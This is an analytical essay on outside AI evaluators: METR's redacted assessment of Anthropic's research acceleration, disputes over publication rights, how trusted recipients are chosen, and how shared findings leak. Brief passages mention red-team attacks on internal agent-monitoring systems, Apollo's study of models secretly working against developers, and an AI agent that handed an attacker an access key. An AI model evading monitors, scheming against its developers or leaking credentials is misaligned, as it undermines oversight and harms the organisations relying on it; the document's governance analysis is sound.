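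Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were good, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were small and mainly covered how Anthropic filters its data and trains its models. METR agreed that publishing these details could plausibly help competitors. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR vouched for this, so readers had some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

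The only removed material that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models. On METR's advice, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in compute, without publishing the figure.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic also checked METR's own review before publication, and made no changes. METR's understanding was that Anthropic was checking for leaked secrets and had no say over the conclusions, but that understanding was informal.

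### Drafts, omissions and vetoes

When an evaluator comments on a draft, the developer can fix the faults before the public sees them. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of METR's complaints. The fixes improved the report, but readers learned less about the quality of Anthropic's original reasoning.

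In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its simple remedy was to publish both reviews and tell readers to refer to the first. It did the same in May for a section of another Anthropic report, about the risk that AI could automate research and development.

METR's May review shows that a reviewer working under confidentiality can still be blunt. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no".

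Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions that time, but the report depended heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, most of which Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether leaving this material out was appropriate. A reviewer who comments only on redactions will miss facts that the company never put in its report.

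METR also ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access, between 16 February and 16 March 2026, to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR states at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

Anthropic had more power over a smaller review that October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could redact any part of their text or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the three METR researchers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Still, readers can't easily interpret an unused veto, because they may never hear of a review that a developer blocked. Jurkovic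 and colleagues expected different terms in future.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

By then METR was well into a much larger project at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", an arrangement the industry calls embedded evaluation.

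The team's work added up to about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews, saw forecasts for a future model, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and staff use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

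Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. A developer that controls access can prevent an awkward finding as well as redact one, though in this case METR was able to tell the public that the check had been planned.

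METR published its results on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and gradable results) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many tests. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

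The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

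METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

### What METR could say about the cuts

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

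METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include estimates of algorithmic progress, which is improvement from better methods rather than more computing. The table discloses that METR saw these estimates, but not what they were. METR says that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions, though it found some hard to describe without revealing the withheld information. The table is a little like the index of records that the White House produced in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, except that the people who wrote METR's descriptions wanted the evidence published.

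Sorted by conclusion, the evidence divides roughly like this.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI now causes most of the acceleration | Remarks from interviews, informal staff polls and METR's guess of about 80% | Some of the evidence for weighing AI against other causes |
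| No clear bottleneck lies ahead | The conclusion itself | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts |

The public scores alone are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, so METR's estimate of "around twice" rests partly on evidence that nobody else can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Another evaluator might have reached a different number from the same material.

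Anthropic let METR publish scores for unreleased models, which gave the public new evidence about the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone judging only by released models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder to sustain.

Readers can also build on a conclusion they can't check. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if progress has doubled. Cotra treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress.

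Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff voted by emoji in a chat channel and put their own speed-up at about 12 times. This appears to match Cotra's calculation well, but METR treated the votes as very loose evidence. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking it did.

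### Just under a factor of two

METR also used its access to check a public claim by Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

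A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses it in a threshold. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

Someone who read only the public report would have concluded that Anthropic's speed-up was below two, but couldn't have told whether it was, say, 1.3 or 1.97. A legislator could reasonably have decided that there was still time before the question became urgent. A reader of the private version would have seen that the company was very close to two and unsure which side it was on.

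Chan and Huamani report that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

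Anthropic's sentence was defensible because its best estimate was below two. The usual reason for withholding details is to protect training secrets, but it is hard to see which secret a rounded figure would have revealed in August, since Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of "around twice" three months later. Without METR's access, the public would not have known how much uncertainty the sentence left out.

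By early November, Anthropic had changed its position, stating in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, based on METR's public report.

### The argument over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish.

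The companies feared that evaluators who had worked inside one developer would take its secrets to another. One proposal was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. This restriction would make it harder for evaluators to compare developers, as METR had done in its four-company pilot.

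A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the developers, told Reuters that information developers consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. Arguments over redactions are often about this kind of information.

Both companies disputed parts of this account, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while newly hired firms must let it review and approve their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators may say so when the cuts are large.

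The two people told Reuters that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. So the companies' replies may describe where the negotiations ended up more than where they started. Reuters also saw a contract for such evaluations. According to Stan, developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Those terms would be far more generous than METR's terms at Anthropic.

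Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic set out its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It instead gives evaluators deep access and expects them to share evidence as well as reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

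The November assessment can be consistent with both these terms and the promise of no "editorial control", because METR chose its methods and wrote its own conclusions, and Anthropic removed facts. But the more supporting evidence a company removes, the less it matters that it didn't edit the conclusion. METR could tell the public that Anthropic was speeding up, although it couldn't show most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Under Anthropic's terms for new firms, readers would also have to wonder whether the company had approved the conclusion.

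Outside evaluators have published unwelcome findings about OpenAI as well. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside the company and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An evaluator with short-term access can report a flaw but has to rely on the developer to say whether it has been fixed.

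### The developers' case for redaction

Anthropic says its redactions in November were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because if METR had published estimates of how much each new training method had helped, rivals would have learned which methods to copy and which to ignore, and some of them might be less careful than Anthropic. Amodei had also called on the industry in September to slow down, so it would have been odd for his company to help competitors speed up.

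Navaie's rule of being open about evidence and closed about capability is little help here, because the estimates that give the best evidence of how fast Anthropic is improving would also guide others in making the same improvements.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, made a similar argument and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa observes that METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it. METR had explicitly judged Anthropic's 2025 redactions justified on balance, but those were small and marginal to the argument. The 2026 redactions covered most of the best evidence.

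Developers also have reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. However, this is mainly a reason to limit what evaluators store on their own computers, since removing details from a published report doesn't protect the notes behind it.

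The strongest argument for letting developers redact reports may be that they then give evaluators more access. METR described what it saw at Anthropic as "unprecedented", and a company with no power to cut the report would probably have shown METR less. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all.

The same arrangement puts pressure on the evaluator. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These disclosures are to METR's credit, but they also show how much the public, which cannot see the evidence, depends on METR's willingness to displease a company whose cooperation it needs.

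### Parliament asks for the full report

One way to reduce that dependence is to let someone else read the unredacted version. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for it.

On 4 December, Anthropic refused to release the information. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

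Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in private. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced his concern that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given. A committee of MPs will not train a rival model, so the information could help competitors only if it leaked. Like METR, the committee could tell the public whether it agreed with the conclusions but not why. Its members would also need expert help to judge the evidence. But Anthropic would not have chosen the committee, and the committee does not need the company's goodwill to keep working. If Anthropic doesn't trust the committee to keep the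 document safe, it could let specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, with which it already works, read the document on the committee's behalf.

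## Who counts as a trusted party, and who decides?

Anthropic gave METR evidence that it would not show to a House of Commons committee. Anthropic had chosen METR itself, after working with it for some time. Most selective sharing starts this way, with whoever holds the information choosing a recipient they already know.

Before sharing sensitive research, a researcher needs to know whether a possible recipient can understand it, whether they will keep it confidential, what they want it for, and whether someone could steal it from their computers. Each of the usual criteria for choosing recipients covers only some of these questions.

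| Ground | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Personal acquaintance | Discretion and motive, over years of contact | Computer security, and faults that friends overlook |
| Vouching | Discretion and motive, at second hand | Computer security, and able people whom nobody in the group knows |
| Employer | Computer security, and some competence | The individual's motive, and what they do after changing jobs |
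| Credentials | Competence | Discretion, motive and computer security |
| Security clearance | Discretion, and exposure to blackmail or foreign pressure | Competence, and commercial motives |
| Contract | Willingness to make a binding promise | Almost everything else, until someone breaks it |
| Membership of a body | Acceptance of shared rules, and sometimes computer security | Differences between members, who may be rivals |

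The best basis for trusting someone depends on the task. OpenAI arranges three kinds of outside testing: independent evaluations of dangerous abilities, reviews of its methods, and trials in which experts use a model on real tasks in their field. A biologist testing a model on laboratory questions mainly needs credentials. Someone who reviews how the company measures risk may see unreleased results, so discretion matters as much as skill.

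Contracts and clearances are both backed by law, but they work at different times. A company that relies on a nondisclosure agreement has to find out who leaked and then sue, probably after the secret has lost its value. Officials look into a person's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct before granting a clearance. However, they are looking for people who might betray their country, and may see no problem with someone who plans to join a rival developer next year.

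### How much is a friend's word worth?

Suppose Ana runs a small group that shares dangerous prompts. She trusts Ben, Ben vouches for Chloe, and Chloe vouches for Dev, whom Ana has never met. If each of these three judgements has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 86%. With ten judgements, it falls to about 60%. Ana might hesitate to admit someone through a three-step process that goes wrong 14% of the time, but each person in the chain sees only a 5% risk.

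This calculation assumes that the judgements are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. But friends rarely judge people independently. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all formed their opinions by talking to the same mutual friend, they will tend to be right or wrong together. This makes the chain safer than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where the three judgements are always either all correct or all mistaken, the chain is sound 95% of the time.

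Some vetted cybersecurity groups ask for two sponsors, but the second sponsor adds much less protection if both rely on the same friends. If two sponsors are each wrong 5% of the time and judge independently, both will be wrong in one case in 400. If the second repeats the first's opinion half the time, both will be wrong in about one case in 38, or about ten times as often. A group can guard against this by asking how each sponsor knows the newcomer, and by counting two sponsors as one if they rely on the same person's word.

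A worse failure of independence occurs if Dev is dishonest, because he can then vouch for his accomplices. Nobody should assume his judgement of them is 95% likely to be right.

### From a first exchange to expulsion

METR's work shows how an outside evaluator's relationship with AI developers can grow. When METR was still called ARC Evals, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before release, but noted that to judge the model reliably it would need the final version and the chance to train it further. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR describing its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, in which the companies supplied computing credits and some non-public access. The post also quotes METR's call for formal arrangements.

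In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. By October, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and a workspace at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

After choosing a recipient, the sharer has to settle what the recipient may see, keep and repeat. At present, each pair of organisations largely works out these terms for itself. A Google-supported paper from the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) proposes common tiers of access for outside parties.

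A cautious sharer starts with something that would do little harm if it leaked, such as a jailbreak that no longer works. The Frontier Model Forum's members practised sharing with published material for the same reason. A trial like this catches careless people better than malicious ones, because someone who hopes to get a more valuable secret later has good reason to handle the first one carefully.

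When the material is more sensitive, the sharer will want to monitor how the recipient uses it. But *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator lacks privacy from the developer. For example, a developer that can read every test prompt learns what the evaluator suspects, and could fix those particular faults before the evaluation ends.

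The last resort is to expel a trusted party, as Microsoft did in 2012 to a security company that had broken its nondisclosure agreement. An expelled party receives no new secrets but still knows the old ones. A developer can also use expulsion to punish criticism instead of leaks. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice".

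### Why reputation works better in a small field

Conjecture thought outside collaborators would keep quiet for fear of ruining their reputations, because so few people worked on alignment. Game theorists would call this a repeated game, in which the same people keep meeting and can punish each other for past behaviour.

Suppose access to a group's research is worth *v* a year to a recipient, who values each coming year at a fraction *δ* of the year before it. All the future years together are worth *δv*/(1 − *δ*). The recipient could make a one-off gain *g* by leaking, and the group has a probability *q* of tracing the leak and expelling the culprit. A purely selfish recipient will keep the secret only if

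*g* ≤ *q* × *δv*/(1 − *δ*).

If *δ* is 0.9, future access is worth as much to a recipient as nine years of access now. A group that always catches leakers is therefore safe unless somebody offers the recipient more than that. If the group catches only one leaker in three, an offer worth more than three years of access is enough to make leaking worthwhile.

As a field grows, *q* falls, because there are more suspects and each knows less about the others. An expelled leaker also loses less than *v* a year, because other groups may not have heard about the leak and may let them in. *g* rises if companies will pay more for a good idea. A larger field can still enforce secrecy, but it has to rely more on contracts and on formal bodies that keep records of who broke the rules.

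The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, relied on reputation. They employed each other as agents in distant ports and shared news of cheats by letter. By Greif's account, none of them would hire an agent who had cheated another member. Some historians dispute this and think the merchants relied more on courts. Even on Greif's account, the system worked only because membership was limited and news reached everyone.

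People who know each other this well are good at keeping secrets, but they may be poor judges of each other's work, which is the main complaint about the organisations that evaluate AI developers.

### How developers chose their evaluators in 2026

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that in September 2026 the White House preferred to let the industry police itself. An unnamed White House official said the leading companies needed to agree on what they wanted, so the companies chose their own evaluators.

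Anthropic looks for expertise in testing the most capable models and for independence, including financial and operational independence from the company. It is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help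 OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

METR is on both companies' lists, partly because there are few alternatives. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, most of whom don't work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR can afford to grow. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But the money won't immediately get it staff who know how a frontier model is trained, because many people with that knowledge work for the developers.

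Defenders of the present system told Curi that AI research has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of AI developers are well suited to judging those developers' models. Huo (2026) notes in the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain about the state of the science and the field's independence.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

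The financial ties are less direct. METR takes no cash from developers, but Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, which received the money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to end up at METR but admits to having no proof.

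None of this shows that METR softened a finding. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the company's acceleration, which is some evidence against softening. The comparison with other professions is still uncomfortable. Anthropic's chief executive likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have state authority, and that an accountant with comparable personal ties would probably have to step aside.

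### Rules on shares, pay and jobs

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. METR's staff helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so evaluators partly drafted the rules on their own independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares these rules with those of medical and scientific journals and finds several gaps.

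| Tie | Present rule or practice | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Anthropic says evaluators should own none of the company, and AEF-1 requires them to disclose a competitor's stake in them | A donor to the evaluator may own shares in AI companies |
| Control | Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator | A rival developer might |
| Payment | METR takes free use of models but no cash, while Anthropic pays Accenture | Free use is valuable too, and donors have interests of their own |
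| Work at rivals | AEF-1's checklist covers staff who currently also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Jobs and consulting that ended last month |
| Later employment | AEF-1's checklist has no specific question | A job offer that arrives during the evaluation |

The gap in disclosing recent work is the easiest to close. The journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman found a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman also found a former OpenAI employee who worked on a METR report covering OpenAI, and that report's AEF-1 checklist does not include the person's old job.

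Bak-Coleman also cites the METR team member who had job talks with Anthropic. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, and disclosed the talks separately. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose conflicts of interest, and METR's own policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and report the rest. A careful evaluator can therefore make up for a weak checklist, so the checklist matters more when the evaluator is less careful.

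Ownership can complicate the choice of a trusted party. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The Information later reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had rejected the idea. Goodfire now assesses models for OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to do the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

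People disagree about whether developers should pay evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair payment, as in larger and older industries. Evaluators that refuse payment depend on donors instead. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators. He asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

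Accenture has the opposite problem. It is Anthropic's largest customer for the programming tool Claude Code, and Anthropic will fund its evaluation work directly, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but it has built its own work around Claude, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

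Later employment may be the hardest tie to regulate. A rule barring evaluators' staff from joining a developer for a year after assessing it would remove the most obvious temptation. But it would also put off recruits, because developers are the main employers in the field, and evaluators are already short of staff.

### Who else could do the choosing?

A government could appoint the evaluators. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Developers of any size could have Scale test their models and then decide whether to share the results with the institute. In June 2025 Meta, a frontier developer, took a 49% stake in Scale. Because an evaluator's ownership can change after it is chosen, whoever chooses it has to keep checking its independence.

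The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules that would give the European Commission broad access when it evaluates a general-purpose model. The Commission could inspect the weights and the computers that run the model, and have any access that the developer's own employees have. The developer could not remove these evaluators for being difficult. But a government has its own interests, and companies may fear an export order more than a critical report.

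An accreditation body would instead check evaluators once and publish a list of those that pass. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* models its proposal on Germany's TÜV, a group of inspection associations that grew out of efforts to stop steam boilers exploding. Accreditation could cover competence, computer security and conflicts of interest, so that each developer wouldn't have to repeat the same checks. Governments have begun to work on common criteria. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the EU, calls outside evaluators crucial to trust in AI. But if developers can still choose from the list, they can pick the evaluator they expect to be most lenient.

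A neutral intermediary could prevent this by collecting money from all the developers and assigning evaluators itself. Good evidence for this approach comes from pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with factories that had to hire their own auditors. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

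AI evaluation would be harder to organise this way. A second team can measure a chimney again in an afternoon, but repeating METR's work at Anthropic would take months and give more people access to the company's secrets. Random assignment also needs many qualified evaluators with few ties to the companies they might assess. Developers would have to give up control of both the money and the choice of evaluator. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, but that statement covers only the money, not who chooses the evaluator.

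## How do privately shared findings leak?

Careful vetting reduces the risk that a recipient will betray a secret, but secrets also get out without betrayal. Someone can break into a recipient's computers, or an employee can accidentally leave files open to the public. People take what they know to their next job, and readers can sometimes work out a secret from what its owner has published. A secret can also end without a leak if somebody else makes the same discovery.

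### LLaMA's approved researchers

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a group of language models that it would give only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a link to download the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. The leaker was apparently one of the approved researchers. CyberScoop found that someone had asked Meta to add the link to the company's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

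Meta could not get the copies back, and independent developers were soon building on them. In July the company let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

Two US senators complained to Meta about its "seemingly minimal" protections (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They asked how many researchers the company had approved and how it had vetted them. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta therefore had less to lose from a leak than most developers, so the case is a poor test of how well strict vetting works.

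### The Google memo

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, posted a memo on the company's internal servers arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI could stay ahead of developers who share their models openly. Staff quickly passed it around, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023).

An anonymous person then shared the memo on a public Discord server. On 4 May the research firm SemiAnalysis published it. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) said they had verified that the memo was genuine, but stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The public doesn't know whether the anonymous person worked at Google, but an insider probably let the memo out at some point.

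The leaked Google memo revealed more about strategy than technology. Competitors learned that a Google engineer thought the company had "no secret sauce" and wanted it to open up its AI platform (Daniel, 2023, *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*). The memo would have been easier to contain if fewer people had wanted to read it. Each colleague who forwards a document adds readers the author didn't choose.

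### Break-ins at OpenAI and METR

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology, but didn't reach the systems on which the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board that April, but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell federal law enforcement, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

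The public learned of the 2023 breach of an internal OpenAI forum from the New York Times in July 2024, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. OpenAI said it had fixed the underlying weakness. Some employees worried that a government such as China's could break in the same way. A forum like this can be worth stealing from even if it contains no code, because researchers use it to explain which ideas worked and which failed.

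The 15-month silence also matters for selective sharing, because an organisation that shares a finding needs to hear promptly when a recipient has a break-in so that it can judge whether the finding is still secret. A sharing agreement should therefore require recipients to report break-ins even if they think the intruder took nothing.

METR was more open about its two near misses in 2026. In August it published a detailed account of both and said it believed nobody had accessed sensitive information (METR, 2026).

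The March incident began when a researcher with no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal rented server, through an app written largely by AI. A bug silently disabled the login, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for the key that gave METR access to a developer's public models, then used up about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted its staff, who were also used to evaluations that consumed enormous amounts of computing.

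In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tried to trick staff into revealing passwords and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching one of its databases. A bug in the tool could have let outsiders read unpublished data, including some sensitive model outputs that METR had put in that database by mistake. An independent security researcher found the bug, reported it and received a reward. The hackers had tried the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

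The May attack is better evidence that trusted recipients become targets, because the March attacker was probably just scanning new websites for exposed keys. METR hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. This account comes from METR itself, which had the most to lose from reporting anything worse, though an outside security firm confirmed its findings about March.

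### Anthropic's unlocked files

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files without being hacked. Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) that anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them from the system that ran the company's website. The files included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos.

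Anthropic closed off the files after Fortune told it about them. It blamed "human error" and said the files were early drafts that revealed nothing about its core infrastructure, AI systems or customers. But it also had to confirm that it was testing a new model, which it called a "step change" in capabilities. According to the exposed draft, the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks, so outsiders learned about a dangerous capability before Anthropic chose to announce it. Within days, the company also accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026).

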